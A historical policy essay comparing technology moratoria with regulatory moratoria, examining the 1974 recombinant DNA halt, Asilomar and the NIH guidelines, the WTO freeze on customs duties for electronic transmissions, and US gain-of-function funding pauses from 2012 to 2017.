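# Moratoria on technology and moratoria on regulation: a historical comparison

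## Two kinds of moratorium and how to compare them

A moratorium is a halt to an activity, agreed or imposed, that its backers present as temporary. The word comes from Roman law, where an emperor could grant debtors more time to pay, and it now covers the suspension of almost any activity, from nuclear testing to commercial whaling. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compared twelve moratoria and placed the moratorium somewhere between consent and prohibition. A moratorium may end in a ban, or the activity may resume, with or without new limits.

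A technology moratorium halts the development, testing or use of a technology, while a regulatory moratorium halts the making or enforcing of rules or taxes on it. In 1974, a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The biologists stopped this work, but governments remained free to legislate. An example of a regulatory moratorium is the promise by members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded films. It lasted from 1998 until March 2026, with two gaps, and the trade in downloads grew during that time. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) traces the history of this promise.

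People also argue over the label. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for several years up to 2004, and most observers called that a moratorium. The EU's official position, Herzog and Parson report, was that there had never been one, only the normal caution of a prudent government. The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* calls it odd that some people resist the word while admitting that scientists' self-regulation has produced an "effective moratorium". Whatever the label, a comparison depends on which activity stopped and whether anyone expected it to start again.

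### Legal forms, and what happens when nobody acts

A voluntary pledge is the form of moratorium with the least legal force. In early 2012, scientists who worked on bird flu called a sixty-day halt to some of their experiments. In WUTC's *Scientists Debate How To Conduct Bird Flu Research* (2012), Paul Berg, a veteran of the 1970s halt, compared the new one to it. A group that makes such a pledge can usually enforce it only through moral pressure. The work stays legal, so when a dated pledge expires, each laboratory may resume without permission. A pledge with no end date lasts as long as people feel bound by it.

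Governments can also impose a technology moratorium just by withholding public money, which places no legal limit on privately funded work. In October 2014, the United States paused funding for certain gain-of-function studies, which give viruses new abilities such as spreading more easily. A commentator in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015) called the pause a "kind of" Asilomar, after the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. If officials tie a funding pause to a finding about risk and set no end date, it continues by default until somebody decides to release the money.

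Inaction has the opposite effect under a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in this default, which matters a great deal because passing any law takes so much effort. Elbridge Gerry made a similar point in the first United States Congress: if a law had no end date, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. With an end date, either can block its renewal. A sunset clause alone does not determine whether a law will lapse. Congress let the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years, but in March 2006 it renewed most of the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law of 2001.

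An appropriations rider, a condition attached to a yearly spending law, lasts an even shorter time. Riders often bar an agency from spending on a named task, and Congress has used one to keep American regulators from considering heritable genome editing, meaning changes to DNA that later generations would inherit. Unless Congress renews it, a rider expires with its spending law, so in principle legislators must reconsider it every year. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding for the same reason, arguing that it would oblige Congress to debate the army regularly and in public. Gersen is less sure that expiry leads to careful review, because a renewal may get less scrutiny than the original law did. A rider can easily pass from one year's bill into the next with nobody arguing for it, as part of legislation that the government needs to keep running.

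When states decide by consensus, each member has a veto, and its effect depends on whether the moratorium has an expiry date. The WTO's freeze on customs duties had to be extended periodically. According to the US trade office's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members agreed in March 2026 to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. The freeze lapsed, and a later meeting of the WTO's General Council closed without a decision to restore it, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports. The freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica has no expiry date, so it has held for decades without needing an extension.

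The two kinds of moratorium also differ in what happens when they expire. A laboratory can resume work the day after a technology moratorium lapses, but the end of a regulatory moratorium changes nothing for the industry until a government drafts a rule, passes it and works out how to enforce it. Jose, for example, does not expect countries to start charging duties on downloads at once, given the practical difficulties. Supporters of a regulatory moratorium can therefore lose the vote on renewal and still keep most of what they wanted for some time. According to the legal analysis in *After the sunset*, a temporary law can also continue to influence behavior after it expires.

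Many moratoria have no end date but an exit condition, an event or finding that is supposed to end them. If the condition is too vague or demanding to meet, the moratorium becomes a ban in practice. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, a guide to proposals for halting sunlight-reflection experiments, says this happened with germ-line gene therapy.

### The case for each

According to Herzog and Parson, a technology moratorium makes most sense when an activity may cause severe, perhaps irreversible harm that people understand poorly, when nobody yet has the knowledge, legal authority or political support to control it, and when the activity is growing, so that each month of delay makes the problem larger. Under those conditions, one careful laboratory or company achieves little by stopping alone, because its rivals continue and the hazard remains. A collective halt removes the penalty for caution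 and gives everyone time to assess the risk before it spreads. The same reasoning supports the long international halt proposed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues that a halt may be the only way to gain enough time to solve critical safety problems in artificial intelligence.

Supporters of a regulatory moratorium start from the premise that legislatures know little about a technology that few people have used. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* is about how to control hazards, but it supplies some of the best material for this argument. Public debate tends to group many techniques under one name, such as nanotechnology or synthetic biology. Rules written for the whole group then restrict harmless uses and miss harmful ones, and researchers easily got around clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. An early rule is also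 hard to remove, because repeal takes a new law and firms that have already paid to comply may come to like a rule that keeps newcomers out. So supporters ask for a "learning period," in which people use the technology, the real problems appear, and legislators then write rules for those problems.

The case for each kind of moratorium depends on how much harm a first mistake would do. A moratorium on regulation, or learning period, works if the early harms are small enough to learn from and someone can correct them afterward. It is a poor plan for a hazard whose first instance could be a catastrophe. A moratorium on the technology also does harm, to people who would have benefited and who mostly never find out. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2018), in *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences*, argue that policymakers have often overreacted to new biology with bans and pauses where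 discussion or time-limited oversight would have been enough.

Legislators can also pass temporary rules right away. Gersen favors this for newly recognized risks, because a law that must be voted on again lets legislators use what they have learned since. Kysar (2011) disputes that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The dispute also matters for both kinds of moratorium, which are meant to allow time for learning. If a deadline does not by itself make legislators better informed, neither does a pause, unless someone is assigned to gather information.

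Some people back a moratorium for reasons other than learning. In some of Herzog and Parson's cases, opponents thought the activity wrong in itself and accepted a moratorium because they lacked the votes for a ban. In others, governments used a moratorium to keep a dispute quiet while they negotiated about something larger. A company that would prefer never to be regulated has a similar reason to support a learning period. A moratorium's stated purpose is therefore weaker evidence of what it will do than its terms are.

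### The Collingridge dilemma

Both arguments rely on the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, industries, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

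Collingridge's own example was the motor car. In July 1908 Harold Cox, a member of the British parliament, asked a minister to consider banning from public roads any vehicle that could exceed fifteen miles an hour on level ground. Cox objected that cars stirred up dust and broke the road surface (Hansard 1908). Scientists did not work out how exhaust gases produce smog until the 1950s. A halt to motoring in 1908 might have given engineers time to deal with dust, but nobody would have learned about smog, which takes a great many cars to produce. A freeze on rules until the effects were clear would have lasted some forty years, and by then the car was already part of daily life and the economy.

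Both sides quote Collingridge's sentence that begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Adam Thierer, a critic of early regulation, cites it in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), and Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, cites it in *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (Edge, 2012). Those who want to halt a technology stress the late stage, when control has become too expensive, and conclude that the time to act is now. Those who want to halt rule-making stress the early stage, when any rule is a guess. But stopping a technology also stops much of the experience that would reveal its effects, and stopping the rules gives vested interests time to form.

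Collingridge recommended neither kind of moratorium. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* explains that he wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer decisions that are cheap to reverse, and keep monitoring a technology after it is established. He distrusted large, inflexible systems with long lead times because errors in them take years to discover and are very expensive to correct.

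The dilemma is also more severe in some fields than in others. Parson argues that industrial countries have controlled many technological risks rather well, often because new products caused harm in familiar ways, such as through a known pollutant, so regulators knew what to look for. In laboratory research, knowledge of the risk may be very poor, but control is strong because public funders provide the money and the researchers form a small community whose members know one another. A technology moratorium should therefore be easier to maintain in a laboratory science than for a product already on sale. Parson puts artificial intelligence among the diffuse, loosely defined technologies where both knowledge and control are weak.

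### Six questions for every case

Moratoria differ so much in subject that comparing them requires asking the same questions of each. Scholars have seldom made such comparisons; Herzog and Parson found no earlier study that drew on more than two cases. Six questions are enough for the comparison.

1. Who declared it? Practitioners who halt their own work bring knowledge and goodwill. They may also hope to head off stricter rules from outside.
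2. Whom did it bind? Sometimes the people who declare a moratorium bind only themselves. Congress can bind the states through preemption, the power of federal law in the United States to override state law, as it did with internet taxes, or it can bind one of its own agencies, as it did with passenger safety in commercial spaceflight.
3. What did it exempt? A grandfather clause spares those already doing the thing when the moratorium begins. A technology moratorium also has to leave room for the research that would settle whether the hazard is real.
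4. What did people do in the meantime? The halt only makes room for risk assessment or rule-writing, and someone still has to do that work.
5. How did it end? It may lapse, or give way to rules or to a ban. It may also go through renewal after renewal until it is permanent in all but name.
6. What can anyone show to have followed from it?

The effects of a moratorium are hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. No WTO member charged customs duties on electronic transmissions while the promise not to do so was in force, but Jose thinks the practical difficulty of collecting such duties probably did more to prevent them than the promise did. It is just as hard to tell whether a moratorium prevented a disaster. No catastrophe followed when recombinant DNA research resumed, and Parson observes that one can read this as good management of a real risk or as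 a lucky gamble.

Two comparisons can partly substitute for knowing what would have happened without a moratorium. One can compare people whom the moratorium bound with people whom it did not, such as publicly and privately funded laboratories, but public agencies' decisions also influence researchers who take no public money. One can also compare the years before and after, but new technologies change quickly anyway. People agree most readily to stop work they can easily do without, so a record of well-kept moratoria may mostly reflect how little the participants gave up. There is usually firmer evidence on the narrower question of whether anyone completed the risk assessment or wrote the rules that the halt was meant to allow time for. Herzog and Parson would judge a risk-control moratorium mainly by this kind of contribution to the wider work of managing the risk.

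## Recombinant DNA: the scientists' moratorium of 1974

Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the usual way of joining DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids in addition to their chromosome. A researcher extracts the plasmids, cuts them open with an enzyme, and cuts up the DNA of another cell, perhaps a frog's, in the same way. When the researcher mixes the two in a test tube, some plasmids close up again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The researcher then puts these plasmids back into bacteria, and every time a bacterium divides, each daughter cell gets a copy. A flask of bacteria can thus make many copies of a single gene. If the bacteria can also read the gene, they make its protein, such as human insulin.

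Nearly all the researchers used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Scientists feared that an altered strain might escape from a laboratory, settle in people and pass on its new DNA. At worst, they imagined bacteria that resisted antibiotics, made toxins or carried cancer-causing genes from tumor viruses.

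### From one experiment to a public letter

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumors, into *E. coli*. She described the plan at a summer course, and one of the instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to urge him to drop it. Berg at first saw no real danger, but after talking to colleagues he shelved the work. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes what the laboratory lost as a result. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis found that one enzyme left "sticky" ends when it cut DNA, which made the pieces easy to join. Mertz had by then made molecules that might have let her clone a gene before anyone else, and she destroyed them. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the same enzyme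 on bacterial plasmids in 1973. Later that year they copied frog DNA in bacteria with John Morrow, another of Berg's students.

Boyer described the plasmid work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire. Most of those present voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), the meeting's co-chairs, wrote to the academy's president that certain hybrid molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public. They suggested a study committee but did not ask anyone to stop the experiments. The academy gave the job to Berg, who was already getting requests for materials. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of these requests came from scientists planning the same kind of tumor virus experiment that he had given up.

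Berg's committee met in April 1974 and published its recommendations that July. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- building new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have, or that combined resistances to clinically useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature;
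- joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to self-copying DNA, such as plasmids or the DNA of other viruses.

The committee treated ordinary animal DNA more leniently. Many animal cells contain sequences that resemble those of tumor viruses, so the committee wanted colleagues to weigh experiments with this DNA carefully, but it did not ask them to wait. All other recombinant DNA work could continue.

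The committee asked for a moratorium on only a short list of recombinant DNA experiments. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that it kept the list short partly to improve the chance that other scientists would accept it. Many later accounts wrongly describe a broader halt. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes a moratorium on recombinant DNA research as a whole, and a federal court ruling reprinted in Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* refers to a halt to "all recombinant experiments." Some laboratories may have stopped more than the committee asked, since Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that research around the world paused officially or unofficially until the next conference.

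The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk." They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to run hazard experiments and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. The moratorium would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Better containment could therefore end the halt before anyone had measured the risk, which is roughly what happened.

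### Why it held

The moratorium lasted seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975, and Cook-Deegan knew of no violation. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a violation could have gone undetected. But the field was small, its members followed one another's work closely, and a secret success would have been hard to publish. Berg had already given up his own experiment under peer pressure, after a phone call.

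NIH paid for most of this research, and scientists were used to taking guidance from its committees, but it did not make compliance with the moratorium a condition of its grants. It imposed that condition only for the rules that came afterward. The scientists had their own reasons to comply. They were giving up a few kinds of experiment for a few months, with a conference already planned to reconsider the matter, and many of them expected outsiders to step in if they did nothing. Even so, before the conference met, James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was calling himself a "jackass" for having signed the letter.

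### Asilomar

About 150 people met from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Most were molecular biologists. Sixteen were journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended, and a few were lawyers. At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organizers, excluded two subjects from discussion: the genetic engineering of human beings and the military uses of gene splicing.

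For most of the meeting the scientists disagreed about how to rank dangers that nobody could measure. Lawyers spoke on the last evening, and the law professor Roger Dworkin explained the legal liability that scientists and their institutions might face if recombinant DNA harmed someone. Grace reports that his talk frightened the audience and pushed it toward making recommendations. The organizers worked through the night on a statement and presented it the next morning. They had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one and approved the statement by a large majority. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against it.

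The main points of the agreement were that most work should resume and that containment should match the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of physical containment. The lowest was ordinary good practice, with no eating or smoking in the laboratory. The highest involved air locks, showers on leaving and treated exhaust air. The statement put even more weight on biological barriers, meaning bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive or spread outside the laboratory.

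| Experiment | Berg letter, July 1974 | Asilomar statement, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin genes | Defer | Defer |
| New antibiotic resistance | Defer | Moderate or high containment where the bacteria are established human pathogens |
| Animal virus DNA joined to plasmids | Defer | Weakened hosts and moderate containment |
| Unsorted DNA from warm-blooded animals | Weigh carefully | Weakened hosts and moderate containment |
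| Unsorted DNA from cold-blooded animals | Weigh carefully | Safest available hosts and low containment |
| DNA from highly pathogenic organisms | No separate rule | Defer |
| Cultures over ten liters that could make harmful products | No separate rule | Defer |

The Asilomar conference ended the moratorium for most of the work but still prohibited a shorter list of experiments, including some the 1974 letter had not mentioned. It also tightened the rules for DNA from mammals and birds. This work now required weakened bacteria that were still under development, so researchers who had been free to proceed with caution during the moratorium had to wait once it ended.

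### The NIH guidelines

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met as soon as Asilomar closed and adopted the conference's recommendations as interim rules. It spent the rest of 1975 drafting permanent ones. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, issued them in June 1976 after a public hearing. The permanent rules applied to the agency's own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976), and other federal agencies soon adopted them.

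The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned each of the others two ratings. The rating for physical containment ran from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory resembled a hospital diagnostic laboratory, and P2 added safety cabinets for some operations. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inward to keep germs from drifting out, and in a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

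The biological rating ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to colonize the human bowel. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain until only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. For EK3, they also had to confirm the weakened strain's safety with tests that included feeding it to animals. The two ratings let the committee relax one kind of protection when the other improved.

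### The 1977 breach

The best-known violation of these guidelines came two years after the voluntary moratorium ended. In early 1977 several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene, and the NIH had certified only two plasmids for use with mammalian DNA. In January its advisory committee provisionally approved a better one, pBR322, pending more data, but the guidelines also required the director's certification. According to Cook-Deegan, Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, heard about the approval by telephone. He apparently took it as permission to use the plasmid and began cloning the rat insulin gene. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid for growth hormone.

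The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realized their mistake. Cook-Deegan's dates fit that claim poorly. He writes that Ullrich knew from a February 4 laboratory meeting that the plasmid was not certified but did not destroy the bacteria until March 19, after the head of his laboratory had talked to an NIH official. Ullrich then cloned the gene again with an approved plasmid, and the university announced the result in May without mentioning the first attempt. The public learned of that attempt from *Science* at the end of September. Investigators at the university and the NIH took no further action, though a federal judge in a later patent case questioned some of their findings.

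The breach endangered nobody. The NIH certified pBR322 that July, and it turned out to be safer than the plasmid Ullrich had switched to. But the breach showed how easily a competitive laboratory could break a rule it found inconvenient. It also stayed out of the news while Congress was deciding whether scientists could police themselves. Cook-Deegan thinks that disclosure in the spring might have wrecked the case for flexible rules, although prompt openness might also have shown that the rules worked.

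When the NIH did act, it used its control over grants. It suspended the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas of Harvard, who called the dangers imaginary, for five months over missing paperwork before investigators cleared him. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without permission. He resigned as department chairman and lost several grants.

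### Cambridge, Congress and the companies

Asilomar's organizers had invited reporters partly so that the meeting would not look secretive, and the coverage drew in people who had had no say at the meeting. In June 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a high-containment laboratory that Harvard was planning. The city council then imposed a moratorium on P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Distillations gives its term as three months and Talbot as six, but it did not end until February 1977.

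Unlike the scientists' moratorium, the one in Cambridge came from elected officials and covered laboratories regardless of funding. The city appointed a review board whose members had no expertise in recombinant DNA, including a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and concluded that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions. The council adopted the report, which made the federal rules binding on all recombinant DNA research in the city. Other towns, New York State and Maryland passed similar measures. The lay board's conclusion was close to the experts', which is fair evidence that the public could have taken part earlier without stopping the work.

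In Congress, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission, with a majority of nonscientists, to license laboratories. Representative Richard Ottinger wanted fines of up to $50,000 and prison terms for breaking the guidelines. Members introduced sixteen bills in all, but none reached the floor of either chamber. Scientists lobbied hard against them, with Berg among the opponents, and Kennedy eventually withdrew support for his own bill. Cook-Deegan adds other causes for the bills' failure: the advisory committee had begun working and had added nonscientists, evidence was accumulating that accidents were unlikely to do harm, and the first cloned genes turned attention to the benefits.

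Since no federal law passed, the rules did not bind private companies. In 1980 the NIH created a formal way for them to comply voluntarily, and by 1983 fifty-one had registered their safety committees with the agency. Companies also asked the NIH for permission to grow bacteria in batches of more than ten liters, which they needed to manufacture insulin and growth hormone. Grace judges that industry followed the guidelines more strictly than most universities did, since it had more money to spend on safety and strong reasons to avoid trouble. The registrations only partly support this, because they cover only the firms that chose to register.

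### The patent

None of these halts applied to patents. In the spring of 1974 Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's technology licensing office, read a newspaper article about using bacteria to make medicines. He persuaded a hesitant Cohen that the university should profit from the technique before industry did. In November, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter calling for restraint, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method of gene cloning.

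Yi recounts that Stanford's lawyer asked the scientists who had published with Cohen and Boyer to sign away any claim to be inventors. Two of them, Morrow and Robert Helling, refused. Morrow asked how anyone could patent methods that public money had mostly paid for, and insisted that the patent must not restrain other researchers. Two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers reported on talks with Stanford's biochemists about how it looked to file for a patent while telling everyone else to go slow. Berg worried that publicity would derail the safety discussion. The patent got little open discussion at the conference, where Helling asked Cohen about it and, by his own account, got no answer.

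Cohen later defended the patent as a safety measure, because Stanford could require licensed companies to follow the NIH guidelines. He also said that he would not profit personally. The Patent Office allowed most of the claims on the process in March 1975, and a year later Boyer co-founded Genentech, which later cloned a gene for human insulin. The scientists who had shown the most restraint gained the least from the technology. Berg's laboratory had stopped short of cloning because of safety concerns, and in Yi's view that left cloning to Cohen and Boyer, who worked with DNA that caused less concern.

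### The evidence that loosened the rules

The most important evidence concerned the bacterium *E. coli* K-12. In June 1977 specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Scientists also learned that bacteria exchange genes across species in nature, which made the laboratory's hybrids seem less novel. In February 1978 Berg drafted a sequel to his 1974 letter, reporting that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm, but he never published it.

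This evidence varied in strength. The Falmouth finding applied to one strain, so the NIH held separate meetings on viruses and plant pathogens. The absence of harm in the 250 studies was better evidence against frequent accidents than rare ones. Even if each study counts as an independent trial, the result is statistically compatible with an accident rate as high as about one in eighty. The case for safety therefore depended mostly on the biology.

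The NIH revised its guidelines in December 1978. It lowered containment for most experiments, exempted those it thought least hazardous, and enlarged the advisory committee to 25 members, at least six of whom had to come from fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. It also set up a procedure for further changes, which then came about every three months. The 1976 version had no such procedure, which had caused delays. In a foreword to former NIH director Fredrickson's memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters argues that the lack of a procedure did more damage than the strictness of the original rules. He puts the total delay from Asilomar and the committee at two or three years at most.

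Fredrickson complains that the restrictions severely limited experimentation and so made it harder to find out what the risks were. By 1980 almost all experiments were at the lowest level of concern, and some of Asilomar's organizers wanted to make the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's chairman kept them mandatory, and Talbot confirms that in 1983 they still bound every institution with NIH money. Distillations incorrectly states that they became voluntary in 1981.

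### A model of self-government?

Asilomar's admirers can point out that scientists raised the alarm about their own work before anyone was hurt, stopped when asked, and wrote rules that they later loosened as knowledge improved. Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, thinks caution was prudent given what was known in 1975. Biochemists who had been handling viruses like chemical reagents also learned proper laboratory safety, which was useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous.

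Critics object to who attended the conference and what the participants agreed to leave out. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research, but did not. Few specialists in public health or the environment attended. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, told the scientists that weighing the risks and benefits was "a social decision." Pollack admitted that he would probably have rationalized away his own concerns if his experiments had been at stake. The organizers answered that the meeting succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. That is a fair explanation of how 150 people reached agreement in four days, but it does not show that the omitted questions could safely wait. One working group called for a treaty to ban military uses, but the conference took no position.

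Critics such as the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky also argue that the scientists regulated themselves to keep others from regulating them. Participants have largely conceded this motive. According to Krimsky, the organizers refused to publish a dissenting group's view at length because visible disagreement might have invited outside control. But Asilomar's publicity helped prompt the local ordinances and the bills in Congress, and those bills failed only after years of lobbying and new evidence.

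It is harder to tell whether the precautions would have prevented a disaster, because the hazard proved close to nonexistent. Grace, who studied the episode as a possible guide to preparing for advanced AI, considered what would have happened if the danger had been real. If organisms escaped once a month and better procedures halved that rate, the harm from a mild stomach bug would be halved, but a civilization-ending pathogen would be delayed by only about a month. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. Grace doubts that the scientists would have shut down a large part of their field on a suspicion of serious danger.

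Berg's view shifted over the years. On television in March 1977 he said that the letter had been right for its time, but that he did not know what he would do if he faced the decision again. That year he told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many of his colleagues. In old age he was proud of Asilomar, though he still thought "we bungled things." He credited the scientists' openness with winning them public trust. He also believed that the prospect of commercial products finally ended the calls for a ban, and he advised publicly funded scientists who were worried about their research to find common cause with the public before companies became involved.

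## Gain-of-function research: funding pauses since 2012

Gain-of-function research changes an organism so that it gains a new ability or improves an existing one. Similar changes often occur in nature, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025). The dispute is about a small part of this research, which changes pathogens in ways that could make them more contagious or more deadly to people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, calls this part "gain-of-function research of concern" in *High Risk Research* (2026). Supporters hope to learn which natural changes to watch for and to prepare for them. Opponents argue that a leak could start a pandemic of the kind the research is meant to help prevent.

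In the 1970s, biologists feared that a harmless bacterium might accidentally become dangerous, and they could relax once they had evidence that it did not. Gain-of-function researchers often start with a dangerous virus and test whether it can become more dangerous, so evidence that the organism is harmless is unlikely to settle the argument.

### The flu experiments and the voluntary pause

H5N1 bird flu passed directly from birds to people in Hong Kong in 1997, killing some of them. Officials stopped the outbreak by killing all the poultry in the markets and chicken farms, which worked because the virus was not spreading between people. In 2011 two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. The researchers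 wanted to know whether bird flu could evolve that ability naturally.

At first the argument was over publication. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that would help someone repeat the work. Then, on January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a sixty-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. Berg's 1974 letter had asked for experiments to measure the hazard, but the flu researchers assured the public that their laboratories were already secure. They wanted the sixty days to explain the benefits of their research and the precautions they took.

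The pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the advisory board reversed its position after reviewing revised manuscripts, though it split twelve to six over Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by June. The researchers continued the pause while the World Health Organization and several governments worked out safety conditions. They ended it in January 2013 with a second letter, in which they said that colleagues in the United States, and those elsewhere with US funding, should wait until the US government had set its own conditions. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, published a review procedure for H5N1 experiments the following month.

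The signers extended the pause past its sixty-day limit until they thought they had enough official backing to resume the research. The pledge applied across borders and funding sources because it bound people rather than grants, but it bound only those who had signed and covered only one kind of virus.

### The funding pause of 2014

The American government imposed the next halt after a run of laboratory accidents, none of which involved the H5N1 experiments. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that its staff had sent live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead to laboratories not equipped to handle them. Dozens of workers may have been exposed. In July, workers clearing out a storeroom on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox. The CDC also admitted that it had shipped a mild flu sample contaminated with H5N1 to an Agriculture Department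 laboratory. If some of the country's best-equipped laboratories could mishandle known pathogens, a laboratory holding a more contagious flu virus might do the same.

On October 17, 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for research that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), the pause was meant to give the government time to assess the risks and benefits of the research. It had no end date and was to last until officials finished that review and adopted a policy. The White House also asked researchers without federal funding to pause such work voluntarily.

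The pause affected 18 projects, and the government later exempted seven of them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. For at least two of the other projects, NIH let the laboratories keep their grants but redirected the money to less risky research, so they had to stop only certain experiments.

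Officials carried out the study that the pause was meant to allow time for. The advisory board commissioned a risk-benefit assessment of about 1,000 pages and an ethics paper, and the National Academies held two public symposia, according to *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* by CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. The board delivered its recommendations in mid-2016. In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the White House told departments what kind of review process to set up. HHS took eleven more months to set out its own process in a six-page document, and NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, after 38 months.

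Studies have not settled whether gain-of-function research is worth its risks. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed literature published mainly between 2019 and 2024 and interviewed eight experts. It found wide agreement that the research can be dangerous and that it has advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but no broad agreement on how far it had directly led to vaccines or treatments. The sample of experts was small, but the lack of agreement is notable eight years after the pause ended.

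### A review group with four cases

HHS called its new process the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. It replaced the 2014 list of three virus types with a general definition. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The framework applied when a project could be "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen in an enhanced form, meaning one made more transmissible or more virulent.

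Outside scientists first judged a proposal's scientific merit. If they noticed work that might fall under the framework, an NIH officer recorded this, but it did not affect the score. NIH staff then decided which of the proposals in line for funding met the definition and sent those to a review group drawn from across HHS. The group applied eight criteria, including that the expected benefits justified the risks, that the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident, and that there was no feasible, equally effective and safer way to answer the same question.

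Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for tighter control, told CIDRAP that the last of these criteria could become meaningless. If researchers ask whether one particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment will answer the question, so the research always passes. Lipsitch doubted that such narrow questions were very useful, since every natural strain is different. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security center at Johns Hopkins, objected to an exemption for virus surveillance. He would also have liked evidence that the framework worked before the government lifted the pause, and suggested that agencies publish what they learned from using it.

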